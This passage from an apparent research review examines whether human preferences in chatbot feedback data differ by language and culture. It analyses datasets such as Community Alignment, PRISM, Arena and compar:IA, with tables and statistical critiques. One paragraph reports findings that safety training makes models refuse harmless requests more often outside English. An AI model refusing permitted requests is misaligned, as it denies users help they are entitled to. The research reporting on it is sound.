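|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | +7.2 | +2.0 | +1.3 | +6.9 | +4.3 | +3.5 |
| Italian | +7.6 | +6.8 | +0.2 | +9.4 | +6.0 | +4.9 |
| Korean | +0.2 | +0.6 | +3.4 | +12.9 | +4.3 | +1.4 |
| Chinese | −14.0 | +4.1 | +1.4 | +26.7 | +4.6 | −2.8 |

The last column is more relevant to WIMHF because WIMHF removes questions with objectively correct answers. Without reasoning tasks, the advantage nearly disappears in Korean and reverses in Chinese. The second set of reward models, based on Qwen2.5-3B, shows a similar pattern in Chinese, losing 11.1 points on chat.

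Hong and colleagues suggest that English training transfers well because it best preserves the multilingual knowledge a model already has. Their results are stronger evidence that abilities transfer between languages than that preferences do. As in M-RewardBench, every translated pair kept its English label, in both the training and test data, so the study can't detect preferences that differ between languages.

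The same limit applies to later evidence from Zhang and colleagues. The English-trained reward model they used averaged 88.2% on M-RewardBench itself, and their study included no human evaluation.

The human judgments in *Reuse Your Rewards* avoid this problem, but they concern whole responses. An English reward model could improve Turkish responses by favoring relevance and clear writing, even if it scores spiritual content incorrectly. Successful transfer makes it unlikely that most important preferences reverse between languages, but it doesn't show whether a particular preference does.

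### Relabeling unsafe choices in several languages

Differences between languages matter most when developers use a feature to change their data. Movva and colleagues did this with Arena's refusal feature. The feature was largest in pairs where one response properly refused a harmful request and the other complied, and voters overwhelmingly chose the one that complied. The researchers swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the 1,000 pairs with the largest values, then trained a reward model on the corrected data.

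Relabeling a small number of pairs raised the reward model's accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%). Its accuracy on other skills, such as math and following instructions, did not change significantly. But both the data and the test were in English.

Suppose that a dataset contains 1,000 such pairs in English and 1,000 in Turkish, and that the feature's values are only a third as large in Turkish. Nearly all of the 1,000 largest values would belong to English pairs. The developer would correct the English labels but not the Turkish ones, and would see a large improvement on an English safety test. This is a realistic concern because *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* found that features miss relevant text more often in Serbian than in English.

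The corrected English pairs might still improve safety in Turkish. In the study by Hong and colleagues, English-trained reward models were at least as accurate on safety as those trained in the target language. But the English training data had no conflicting labels. With 1,000 uncorrected Turkish pairs in the data, a reward model could learn to favor refusals in English and compliance in Turkish. Relabeling only the English pairs and testing safety in both languages would show which happens.

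The feature could also select the wrong pairs. In Turkish, it might respond to any apology, including one that opens a helpful answer, and swapping those labels would train the reward model to reject good responses. Even if the feature selected the right pairs, swapping their labels would make the data less safe if Turkish annotators, unlike Arena's voters, had usually chosen the refusal. Developers could avoid this problem by marking the proper refusal as the chosen response, whatever the original label. They could also select the pairs with the largest feature values within each language, so that no language is overlooked. Before changing any labels, developers could have a native speaker read the selected pairs.

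*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which covers 59 languages, found that English safety results did not predict safety in other languages, so an English score is a poor substitute for testing each language. Adapting harmful prompts to the local culture made them less successful against five of seven leading open models on one benchmark, but more successful against some other models. Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared models with and without safety training in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. In most non-English cases, the training reduced usefulness on harmless requests more than it did in English, and in many of these cases it also provided weaker protection.

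## What makes a preference specific to a language or a culture

When a feature affects choices differently in an English and a Turkish dataset, the cause may be the language, the annotators' culture, or another factor that could be mistaken for either. Existing data provide some evidence that preferences differ between countries, and stronger evidence that they differ among people within a country. However, datasets rarely vary language and country separately.

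### Two definitions

A language-specific preference depends on the language of the text. If the same people judged the same responses in two languages, a given feature of those responses would affect their choices differently in each language. A culture-specific preference differs between cultural groups even when the language, prompt and candidate responses are the same.

Let β(g, L) be a feature's effect on the choices of group g when its members read in language L, with the prompts and the content of the responses held fixed. Then a preference is

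language-specific if β(g, L₁) ≠ β(g, L₂)
culture-specific if β(g₁, L) ≠ β(g₂, L)

A preference can be both. It also counts as language-specific if one of the languages can't express the feature at all.

A cultural group is a set of people who share norms they learned from one another. Researchers usually group people by country instead, because datasets record it, but a country can contain several cultural groups, and members of one group can live in several countries.

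### What can pass for a cultural difference

Two groups with identical tastes can show different preferences in the data if they write different prompts. For example, Turkish users might ask more often how to console a widowed aunt. Giving both groups the same prompts removes this problem.

Annotators from different countries may also differ in ways unrelated to culture, such as age. In the HUMAINE project, described in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compare 28 models. One model, Magistral Medium, ranked first among Americans aged 18–34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups. Comparing young Americans with older Britons would show a gap of nine places, although young people in the two countries ranked the model only one place apart.

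Models may also write worse in one language, so that annotators working in that language choose a response for its fluency and not its content. Native speakers can edit both responses to the same standard before anyone judges them. The content of responses can also vary by language. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) found in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, which introduced Community Alignment, that some models' responses expressed more traditional values in Hindi than in English.

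Individual taste can look like a group preference when only a few people supply a group's preference pairs. Researchers need many annotators in each group, and several judgments from each, to tell the two apart.

### Hard cases

A preference between *sen* and *siz* is language-specific, because English has no such choice. Culture can still matter within a language. French speakers in Quebec tend to move to the familiar *tu* sooner than those in France, so the two groups might have a culture-specific disagreement about the same French response.

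If Koreans preferred prose to lists more strongly than Americans did, even when both groups read the same English responses, the preference would be culture-specific. It would be language-specific if bilingual Koreans preferred prose in Korean but lists in English, which might happen because Korean list items often drop the polite verb endings.

Preferences for religious comfort are harder to classify. A devout Turk and a secular Turk may judge the same Turkish condolence differently, and if so, the relevant cultural group is religious rather than national. But language also matters, because a secular reader who would hardly notice *Allah rahmet eylesin* in Turkish might object to its English translation.

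Annotators may disagree about what an indirect refusal means. A chatbot writing in Japanese might decline a request with *chotto muzukashii desu* ("that's a little difficult"), which Japanese readers would normally take as a no. An American who reads the literal translation may take it as an offer to try, and reject the response for not doing what was asked. Because this disagreement is about meaning, neither definition applies yet. Researchers should first ask annotators whether the response agreed to help, and look for a preference about indirectness only among those who understood it.

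A bilingual person may want a spiritual response in Turkish and a secular one in English. The preference is language-specific because the person is the same, but psychologists would look for a cultural cause. They use the term "cultural frame switching" for cases where a language brings to mind the norms of the setting in which someone uses it. Someone who speaks Turkish with family and English at work may want a chatbot to suggest prayer in Turkish and practical tasks in English. A chatbot that adjusted its answers by country would give this person the wrong kind of response in one of the two languages.

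### Crossing language with country

Researchers can separate language-specific from culture-specific preferences by varying language and country independently. They need to compare judgments made in one language across several countries, such as Spanish in Mexico and Spain, and judgments made in several languages within one country, such as German and French in Switzerland.

The table shows invented effects of the spiritual feature among bilingual people in two countries.

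| | Judging in Turkish | Judging in English |
|---|---|---|
| Living in Turkey | +0.10 | −0.05 |
| Living in Britain | −0.10 | −0.25 |

An ordinary study would compare people in Turkey judging in Turkish with people in Britain judging in English, and find a gap of 0.35. The full table divides that gap into 0.20 for country (the difference down either column) and 0.15 for language (the difference along either row). If the language difference were larger in one row than in the other, the effect of language would depend on the country, and there would be no single correct way to divide the gap.

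Testing bilinguals could make the gap between the countries look smaller than it is among ordinary residents. People in Turkey who read English comfortably have more education than average, and Turkish speakers in Britain may have kept some of the norms of Turkey. Letting participants choose their language adds another source of bias. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, language and country coincided everywhere except in India, where participants chose Hindi or English and split about evenly. A gap between those two groups could reflect region or schooling rather than language. Randomly assigning the language to people who read both would fix this.

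### WIMHF's comparison of countries

WIMHF's analysis of Community Alignment covers half of this design, with one language and annotators from several countries. The table lists the p-values for the five features whose effects varied by country in Movva and colleagues' test.

| Feature | p-value |
|---|---|
| Unstructured prose without an outline or formal letter template | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Traditional, cautious, authority-respecting choices | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
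| Gradual preparation before taking action | 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Environmental sustainability | 4.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| No emphasis on technology-based solutions | 1.3 × 10⁻³ |

A p-value measures how surprising the data would be if every country had the same effect. It doesn't give the size or direction of a difference, so these results don't show whether Indian annotators liked cautious choices more or less than American annotators did. The difference could also be small, since even a small difference can give a low p-value in a large dataset. With 20,000 pairs from each of two countries, a gap of 0.064 between their coefficients would give a p-value of about 0.001. For two evenly matched responses, that gap changes the chance of winning by 1.6 percentage points.

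The feature about outlines and templates seems to involve requests for drafted text, such as letters. Countries have their own conventions for formal letters, so a cultural difference is plausible, but annotators in one country may just have asked for more letters. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts in Community Alignment, so repeating the analysis on those prompts alone would largely control for differences in what annotators requested.

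The dataset's strongest formatting preference, for lists over prose, is not one of the five. It varied with age, education and gender, but not significantly by country.

### How much individuals differ

Movva and colleagues also estimated how much each feature's effect varies from one annotator to the next. They used a random-slopes model, which gives every annotator a separate coefficient:

Pr(annotator a chose A) = σ(α + β_a·z + γ·ℓ), where β_a ~ Normal(β, τ²)

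Here β is the average effect and τ is the spread between annotators. The researchers fitted a regression for each annotator, then pooled the results in a way that removes the variation expected from chance. For prose against lists, β is −0.37 and τ is 0.42, the largest spread of any feature. The researchers estimate that 18% of annotators prefer prose, against the general trend. The normal curve gives similar estimates for other features.

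| Feature | Average effect (β) | Spread (τ) | Annotators with the opposite preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose instead of a list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 18% |
| Prose without an outline or template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Spiritual reflections instead of practical details | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |
| Environmental sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Direct, practical suggestions | +0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |

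Spreads this wide can make groups appear to differ. Two groups of ten annotators drawn from the same country would typically differ by about 0.19 in their average effects for prose, even if each person gave unlimited judgments.

They also weaken some of the results for countries. The regression behind those p-values has no term for the annotator, so it treats 67 choices by one person (the median in Community Alignment) like single choices by 67 people. If each annotator supplies m pairs, the variance of a country's average is larger than the regression assumes by a factor of roughly

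1 + m·τ²/4

For prose without an outline, this is 1 + 67 × 0.22²/4 ≈ 1.8. Dividing the test statistic by 1.8 raises the p-value from 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ to about 10⁻⁵, if all five countries are in the comparison. That is still far below the corrected threshold of 0.0016, so the country difference looks reliable. The sustainability feature has the same spread, and its p-value would rise from 0.0005 to about 0.025, which is above the threshold and makes its country difference doubtful.

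Developers can act on individual taste directly. The researchers used 16 conversations from an annotator to fit a personal coefficient for a single feature, prose versus lists, and changed nothing else. Their predictions for that annotator's other conversations improved slightly, by up to 1.1% in AUC.

### Whether demographic groups matter at all

Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* gives the best evidence for the objection that group preferences are hardly worth looking for. Prolific, a company that recruits people for studies, analyzed about 50,000 votes by people in Britain and the United States and concluded that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain about 1% of how people judge.

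The 1% refers only to how engaged people were, measured by the length of their optional comments, and not to the share of people's choices that demographics explain. "How people judge" also includes such things as whether a voter finds one response better in every respect or makes a trade-off. In a separate result on choices, Prolific's models correctly predicted which response a person would pick about 66% of the time from the conversation, and adding information about the person barely helped.

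In the same data, however, DeepSeek models and Qwen's flagship ranked three to four places higher in the United States than in Britain, while Claude Opus and GPT chat models ranked three to four places higher in Britain. Both findings can be true. Suppose the average effect of prose is −0.37 in one country and −0.27 in another, with a standard deviation of 0.42 in each. Then 19% of people in the first country and 26% in the second would prefer prose, a gap that a developer might care about. But country would account for only 1.4% of the variation between people, and a random person from the second country would like prose more than a random person from the first only 57% of the time.

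Ranks can also exaggerate a difference, because models in the middle of a leaderboard are nearly tied, so small changes in votes move them several places. This also applies to Petrova and colleagues' results, where a model's rank in a group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups.

HUMAINE is a weak test of cultural differences in general. It compares Britain and the United States, which share a language and much else, and 71.5% of its conversations were requests for information. Only 10.5% were about personal advice, where a preference for spiritual or secular comfort would come up.

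The objection is stronger as a warning to developers against treating a national average as a fact about each person. If the effect for people in Turkey who judge in Turkish were +0.10, the invented figure, with a spread of 0.21, about 68% of them would lean toward the spiritual response and 32% toward the secular one. A chatbot that offered prayer to every mourner who wrote in Turkish would disappoint nearly a third of them. It could avoid this by asking the mourner or learning from earlier conversations.

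### Real differences and response styles

In the World Values Survey, people in different countries differ greatly in how important they say religion is. Such differences in stated values need not carry over to which chatbot responses people prefer. Zhang and colleagues compared people's choices among everyday responses in five countries and found that the survey's two main dimensions of values did not explain the differences between countries, though people within each country varied widely.

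Groups that hold the same views can also give different answers because they use the answer scale differently. Some people agree with whatever a question proposes. Others favor the ends of a scale or stay near its middle, sometimes because they consider moderation polite. Suppose that two groups prefer secular responses equally, but the first rates secular responses 9 out of 10 on average and the alternatives 3, while the second rates them 7 and 5. The gaps are 6 and 2, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the first group's preference is three times as strong.

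Choosing between A and B removes most of this. Both groups pick the secular response, and a habit of agreeing can't favor either side when the order is random. People can still differ in how readily they call a tie. In HUMAINE, ties rose from 9.7% of comparisons among people aged 18–34 to 12.5% among those aged 55 and over. Petrova and colleagues model the three outcomes as

Pr(A wins) = e^η / Z, Pr(tie) = ν / Z, Pr(B wins) = e^−η / Z

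where η is A's advantage, ν is the tendency to call ties, and Z makes the three add up to 1. With η = 0.3, response A wins 64.6% of the votes that aren't ties, whatever the value of ν. If a researcher instead counts each tie as half a win, A scores 63% in a group with 10% ties and 59% in a group with 40%, although both groups have the same preference. WIMHF leaves ties out when it estimates preferences, so it largely avoids this problem.

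Forced choices don't remove every artefact. Paid annotators may pick what they think the company wants, and the strength of this tendency may differ between cultures. Researchers also need to know whether a word such as "helpful" means the same thing to each group, which is a question of measurement invariance.

### Cultural knowledge and cultural taste

Annotators from different cultures can disagree about a response because they know different things or because they have different tastes. For example, a response might tell a Turkish mourner that many families hold a *mevlit* on the fortieth day after a death. Any reader who knew the custom would mark the response down if it gave the wrong day, but whether the mourner wants to hear about a *mevlit* at all is a matter of taste. One way to find the cause of a disagreement is to explain the custom to annotators who don't know it. Their choices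 should change if the cause was knowledge, and stay much the same if it was taste.

CARE mostly measures knowledge. Guo and colleagues collected 3,490 questions related to Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture and had native speakers rate 31,700 responses from 1 to 10 for cultural appropriateness. The annotators agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84 to 0.92 (1 is perfect agreement), which would be surprising if they were rating matters of taste. The researchers also asked native speakers whether they knew the correct answer to a question without looking it up, which makes sense only if the question has a correct answer.

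| Type of question | Chinese | Arab | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture-specific things, such as foods or places | 50% | 70% | 17% |
| Opinions about such things | 53% | 90% | 87% |
| Social norms | 96% | 100% | 87% |
| Everyday common sense | 100% | 90% | 93% |
| Language, proverbs and slang | 56% | 20% | 23% |

Native speakers evidently don't always know the answer, especially to questions about Japanese things and proverbs. For these questions, a good reference book might be more useful than more annotators.

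Training on the ratings helped most models. Llama 3.1 8B's average score on Chinese questions rose from 3.78 to 4.88 out of 10, and Gemma 2 9B's from 6.49 to 6.89. Llama's score on Chinese opinion questions rose from 4.16 to 5.90, so the training may have taught it more than facts. But the judge, GPT-4o, scored responses by how well they matched a human reference answer, so a reasonable opinion that differed from it would have lost points. The main group of annotators had only two Chinese and two Arab members, too few to represent the tastes of either culture.

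CARB, a benchmark for reward models, has a similar limit. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, built 8,576 items for ten cultures, each with its own language. The items cover common knowledge, values, safety and language use. For each item, a reward model must pick the best of four responses, so random guessing would average 25%. The best model, Qwen3-235B, averaged 76.5%, scoring 83.4% for German and 69.9% for Arabic.

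The researchers had strong language models write the winning responses from accurate notes about the culture, and had models write the losing ones from notes that didn't match it. People did not freely choose the winners, but human annotators then checked a sample of 200 items per culture, with over 80% agreement. This design is sensible for common knowledge but less convincing for values, the hardest of the four areas. The values questions come from the World Values Survey, and if 60% of Koreans gave one answer and 40% another, choosing a single winner would treat the minority's view as an error.

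CARB scores are still useful for predicting how well reward models work in training. Zhang and colleagues used 17 reward models to train language models, and CARB scores explained over 60% of the variation in the language models' performance on cultural tests. Scores on M-RewardBench, which uses translated English pairs, explained less than 10%. Zhang and colleagues also found that most reward models relied more on surface features, such as an explicit mention of the culture, than on the relevant cultural ideas. Such a reward model could prefer a response that says "in Turkish culture" to one that describes the custom correctly.

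### Training a reward model for one country

If countries have distinctive preferences, a reward model trained on one country's choices should predict them better than a general one. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, tested this with PRISM data from Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. Their method starts from a general reward model. It drops most of the pairs on which that model agrees with the annotator, keeps the rest as potentially distinctive, and gives each pair a weight of

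min(e^(s₊ − s₋), 1)

where s₊ and s₋ are the general model's scores for the chosen and the rejected response. If the rejected response scores one point higher, the weight is 0.37, and if it scores three points higher, the weight is 0.05. This limits the influence of careless or extreme choices. It would also suppress a preference that a country held strongly and the general model had entirely backward.

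The table shows average accuracy over the seven countries for two general reward models.

| Training | OpenAssistant | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (general model) | 58.6% | 62.6% |
| All of the country's pairs | 62.1% | 62.9% |
| Best version of the new method | 63.4% | 63.0% |

Country data added 3.6 points to the weaker model and only 0.3 to the stronger one, so much of what the weaker model learned may have been general good judgment that the stronger one already had. The new method beat ordinary training by at most 1.3 points on average, although the gap reached 6.7 in Mexico. These figures come from few people. The study included countries with more than 20 participants and held out 15% of the participants for testing, so a country with 24 participants would have about four in its test set.

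Oh and colleagues call the pairs that an annotator and the general model rank differently "true country-specific" preferences. By that standard, 45% of the Chilean test pairs are country-specific when OpenAssistant is the general model and 36% when it is Tülu 3. Chileans' preferences don't change with the choice of general model, so the label must also cover the models' errors, individual taste and careless annotation. The researchers acknowledge that the label is a convenience of measurement and that identifying authentic cultural values would require ethnographic work. They also caution that countries are not uniform and that their English data may not reflect preferences in Spanish or Hebrew.

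Ordinary training on all of a country's pairs gave 27% accuracy on held-out disagreements, while training only on the disagreements, without the weights, gave 63%. The gain could reflect shared national preferences, but a model could also achieve it by learning to reverse the general model's predictions, whatever the country. Accuracy on all pairs fell to 47%, which fits the second explanation. Training on Chile's disagreements and testing on Canada's would help distinguish the two. If accuracy were as high on Canada's disagreements as on Chile's, the model would have learned nothing specific to Chile.

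## Whether existing feedback data can reveal cultural preferences

WIMHF and a reward model trained on one country's choices can find a preference only if the candidate responses differ on it. Many feedback datasets lack some of these differences because different language models tend to answer everyday questions with similar values. The Community Alignment dataset has less of this problem, and about two-thirds of it is in the languages that Movva and colleagues left out.

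Measuring a preference also requires enough pairs that differ on the relevant feature. The standard error of a win-rate change is roughly 1/√N, where N is the number of such pairs. The spiritual feature is non-zero in 27% of the pairs Movva and colleagues analyzed. At that rate, 10,000 pairs would give an N of 2,700 and a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so an effect of −25 points would be easy to detect. If only 0.5% of the pairs differed, N would be 50 and the 95% interval for the same effect would run from about −53 to +3. The SAE would probably not learn such a rare feature anyway.

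### What people in five countries chose

Before building Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues surveyed how much people's preferences vary. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India), matching each country's population on age, gender, education and region. The researchers prepared 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom", each with four short responses. Professional translators put the English texts into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. Each participant saw 20 prompts and picked a favorite response to each.

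Llama 3.3 70B wrote all four responses. The researchers selected three of its drafts to differ along one dimension of values, with one at each end and one balanced. The fourth was the model's default response, written without any instruction about values. For 70% of the prompts, the dimension was one of the two main dimensions of the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular-rational values, such as reason and individual autonomy. The second runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance and environmental protection.

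A traditional or survival choice scored 0, a balanced one 0.5, and a secular-rational or self-expression one 1. Each participant's score on a dimension was the average over their choices. The distributions were similar in all five countries, with scores centered on the middle and spread widely to both sides. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the prompts explain the similarity, because the World Values Survey asks about God and abortion, while their prompts were requests for travel tips and help with writing.

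Part of the spread within countries is noise. Participants saw about seven prompts per dimension, assuming the prompts were split equally between the two dimensions. The main analysis excluded every choice of the default response, which Americans picked 61% of the time, so an average American's score is based on about three choices. If everyone picked at random among the other three responses, averages of three choices would still have a standard deviation of about 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1.

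The dropped choices also differ clearly between countries. Italians picked the default response 53% of the time, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. Indians may have liked its values, its style or its Hindi translation less, but the percentages alone can't show which.

### What 21 models produced

Zhang and colleagues then had 21 leading models answer the same prompts 20 times each. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more secular-rational or more self-expressive than the balanced response that participants had seen. GPT-4o's judgments matched the researchers' own labels 80–84% of the time for the traditional dimension and 88–91% for the survival dimension, with little difference between languages.

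In English, nearly all the models scored on the secular-rational and self-expression side. The researchers found that only 41% of people scored at or above the lowest model score on both dimensions. Individual scores are rough, and Americans chose Llama's default response more often than the other three responses combined, so the 41% figure works better as evidence that the models lean to one side of the population than as a count of the people they would satisfy.

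The models' responses leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less uniformly. In Hindi, some models' responses shifted toward traditional and survival values. When prompted to introduce a paper on the importance of Wikipedia, Llama 3.1 8B focused on civic engagement and inclusivity in English, and on free access, neutrality and saving time in Hindi. In a dataset built from such responses, Hindi speakers would be choosing among different values than English speakers would.

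### Asking one model for four different responses

Developers usually get candidate responses by sampling one model several times, or several models once each, with some randomness (the "temperature") in the choice of words. Averaged across models, sets of four responses generated this way for the survey prompts included one expressing traditional values only 15% of the time and one expressing survival values 30% of the time. Raising the temperature did not reliably increase these rates, since more varied wording does not necessarily express more varied values.

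If each response independently has a probability p of being traditional, the chance of at least one in a set of four is

1 − (1 − p)⁴

If all prompts are alike, a result of 15% implies that p, the chance that a single response is traditional, is about 0.04. At that rate, a developer would need about 22 responses per prompt for a 60% chance of including a traditional one, far more than an annotator can reasonably compare.

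Zhang and colleagues instead used negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. They asked one model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values". Traditional values appeared in 60% of these sets and survival values in 53%, although neither was in the instruction.

To test whether this helps training, the researchers compared three sources of responses to the prompts from PRISM. GPT-4o chose the response closest to a given value, and the researchers trained models on those choices. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B expressed that value better after direct preference optimization than the original model did. A result of 50% means that the trained model did no better than the original.

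| Value to learn | One model, ordinary sampling | PRISM's responses from 21 models | One model, negatively correlated sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

Across four training methods, two model sizes and four values, negatively correlated sampling gave the best result in 31 of 32 comparisons. Using the same judge for the labels and the test is reasonable here, because the question is whether a consistent preference can be learned at all. The results do not show that human annotators' preferences are equally easy to learn.

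The method also has drawbacks for studying culture. The range of responses depends on how one model interprets "diverse values", so a spiritual response for a Turkish mourner might offer general words about faith and never mention a *mevlit*. The method can also produce responses that bring in values irrelevant to the request. This may explain the advice to rent formal outfits for the sake of the environment, which annotators rejected. If so, the win-rate change for sustainability would partly measure annoyance at an artificial digression.

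Asking for diverse values also does not vary the form of the language. All four Turkish responses might use *siz*, which would make it impossible to measure whether people prefer *sen* or *siz*. A developer interested in forms of address would have to ask for both explicitly.

### Community Alignment as a first test

Community Alignment uses this sampling method on a large scale. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi. Annotators chose among four responses in each of two to four turns of a conversation and explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. Llama 3.3 70B wrote all the responses. In the first turn, one of the four was its default response.

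Annotators in France, Italy and Brazil were native speakers of their country's language, while those in India worked in Hindi or English, whichever they knew better. The English part that Movva and colleagues analyzed therefore probably comes mostly from Americans and Indians. If so, the differences they found between countries are mainly between those two groups.

Running WIMHF on the other four languages would be the natural first test of whether it works outside English. The dataset is large enough. Suppose that the roughly 154,000 non-English comparisons divide evenly among the four languages, that each counts as one pair, and that half of the Indian annotators worked in English. For a feature whose effect varies between annotators as much as the spiritual feature's does (0.21), the standard error of the difference between French and English is

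√[4 × (1/38,500 + 1/79,000) + 0.21² × (1/505 + 1/1,268)] ≈ 0.017

After correcting for the 32 features tested, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.07. The spiritual feature's effect in English is −0.26, so they could detect even a fairly modest change in French.

Explaining such a difference would be harder, because the annotators differ in more than country.

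| Country | Annotators | Aged 18–34 | Some graduate education or more | Annotators in balanced subset | Aged 18–34 in balanced subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 672 | 42% | 42% | 350 | 40% |
| France | 505 | 45% | 50% | 225 | 33% |
| Italy | 531 | 48% | 45% | 290 | 37% |
| Brazil | 703 | 51% | 22% | 575 | 49% |
| India | 1,192 | 74% | 29% | 775 | 67% |

Zhang and colleagues provide subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but they balanced each country's subset against its own target population. The share of young people is still twice as high in the Indian subset as in the French one, so researchers should add age to the regression or weight the annotators to a common age distribution.

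All annotators also had to know some English, because they had to read instructions and write explanations in it. The researchers caution that the results may not represent people who speak no English. Those people's preferences may differ most from Americans'.

Another trade-off is that the prompts most likely to bring out cultural preferences differ from country to country, which makes languages harder to compare. Annotators judged some prompts that the researchers supplied and wrote others themselves. The supplied prompts are the best basis for comparing languages because professionals translated them from a set of 1,146 English prompts. But the researchers told the model that drafted them to avoid mental and emotional health, physical health and politics, so they probably don't include a message from a grieving user. For their own prompts, annotators were advised to write about something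 important to them, such as religion, family or culture.

### Other feedback in several languages

PRISM contains detailed information about its 1,500 annotators, but only 1% of its 27,172 comparisons are in languages other than English. It can show how people from different countries judge English text, though the median annotator supplied 19 comparisons, versus 67 in Community Alignment.

Arena has far more languages. According to *Chatbot Arena* (2024), 77% of its conversations up to January 2024 were in English and 5% in Chinese, and no other language reached 2%. *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, from the site when it was called LMArena, describes a release of 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025. Among those from the site's new interface, slightly more than half were in English and the rest were in over 100 other languages. The release contains no demographic information,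 but it marks votes from the same session, so researchers can at least account for repeated votes within a session. About 70% of votes were the first in their session. For later votes, the site gave both new models the previous winning response as context, so voters' earlier choices affected the responses they saw next. An analysis of cultural preferences should probably start with first votes.

HelpSteer3-Preference is much smaller. Its researchers built a 13-language reward model, for which Anugraha and colleagues list 40,500 training examples. An even split would give each language only about 3,100, and some parts of the dataset are not multilingual. Smaller collections such as CARE measure cultural knowledge more than taste.

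National arenas can provide a large amount of feedback in one language. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 250,000 votes on the French government's site by February 2026, with about 89% of the data in French. Visitors use the site's suggested prompts for fewer than 6% of queries and write the rest themselves. The site does not require an account or record visitors' age, profession or education. A vote in French could come from Lyon, Montreal or Dakar, so researchers can learn more from the votes about preferences for French text than about the preferences of people in France.

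| Dataset | Comparisons | Languages | Known about the annotators | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 27,172 | 99% English | Demographics and country | Their own | 21 models |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 34% English, four others | Demographics and country | Their own, and translated from English | One model, asked for diverse values |
| LMArena's 2025 release | About 140,000 | Just over half English, over 100 others | Session only | Their own | 52 models |
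| compar:IA | Over 250,000 | About 89% French | Almost nothing | Their own | Over 100 models |

The French site's users are not typical of French speakers. Schools and universities use it heavily, and Termignon and colleagues think its publicity may encourage questions about French culture. Visitors also know that the government may publish their prompts, which discourages confidential ones. Before publication, an automatic filter removes whole conversations that seem to contain personal data, about 5% of all conversations. It could easily remove one in which a user wrote about their father's death and gave his name.

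Votes on native text can still reveal preferences that English features would miss. Zilinskas and colleagues measured vocabulary variety as the share of distinct words within a moving window of 50 words. An increase of one standard deviation in variety was associated with 16.8% higher odds of winning, with length, formatting and model identity held constant. This might be a French preference, since French schools traditionally discourage repeating words, but it might equally be a general preference for good writing or for specific terms. Only the same measurement on votes in other languages could show which explanation is right.

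Termignon and colleagues plan to extend the site to other European languages, starting with Danish, and aim for tens of thousands of votes in each. Using the same interface and models everywhere would make comparisons between languages much cleaner than they are with today's datasets. They are also considering optional questions about users, which would be at least as valuable.

### Differences between languages in arena votes

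Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, argue that language accounts for much of the disagreement among Arena's voters. They analyzed about 89,000 decisive votes from the 2025 release, covering 52 models and 116 languages. They scored each model using a formula that, like the reward model's, turns gaps between scores into probabilities. They calculated the scores from all votes together and then separately for groups of votes, such as those in one language or language family.

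The global ranking gave the actual winner a probability of at least 70% in only about a tenth of the votes. Rankings for single languages fitted the votes in those languages much more closely. The order of the models also changed. Grok-4, third in the global ranking, came last in the ranking for Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hausa.

Much of the pattern in these results could arise without cultural preferences, even though it looks like strong evidence for them. The researchers tested each ranking on the same votes they had used to fit it, and they accepted groups with as few as 50 votes. With 50 votes and 52 models, each model appears about twice on average. Hardly any votes can then contradict one another, so some ranking will agree with nearly all of them even if people voted at random. Random groups of votes did produce less decisive rankings than language groups, but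 this resolves the problem only if the random groups were equally small.

The paper also reports that 72% of decisive votes are cancelled by an opposite vote on the same two models. An ordinary split among people who share a language can produce this figure. If 64 of 100 voters prefer model A, the 36 votes for model B cancel 36 of the votes for A, which makes 72 cancelled votes in all.

Moondra and colleagues also found that a set of five rankings covers over 96% of votes at a margin where the global ranking covers 21%. A vote counts as covered if any ranking in the set predicts it well, and the ranking is chosen after the vote is known. By that standard, a ranking with large gaps between models and its reverse would together cover every vote, including random ones. High coverage therefore does not show that voters fall into five groups with different tastes.

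Even a real difference in rankings need not reflect taste. Grok-4 may have come last simply because it wrote poor Arabic.

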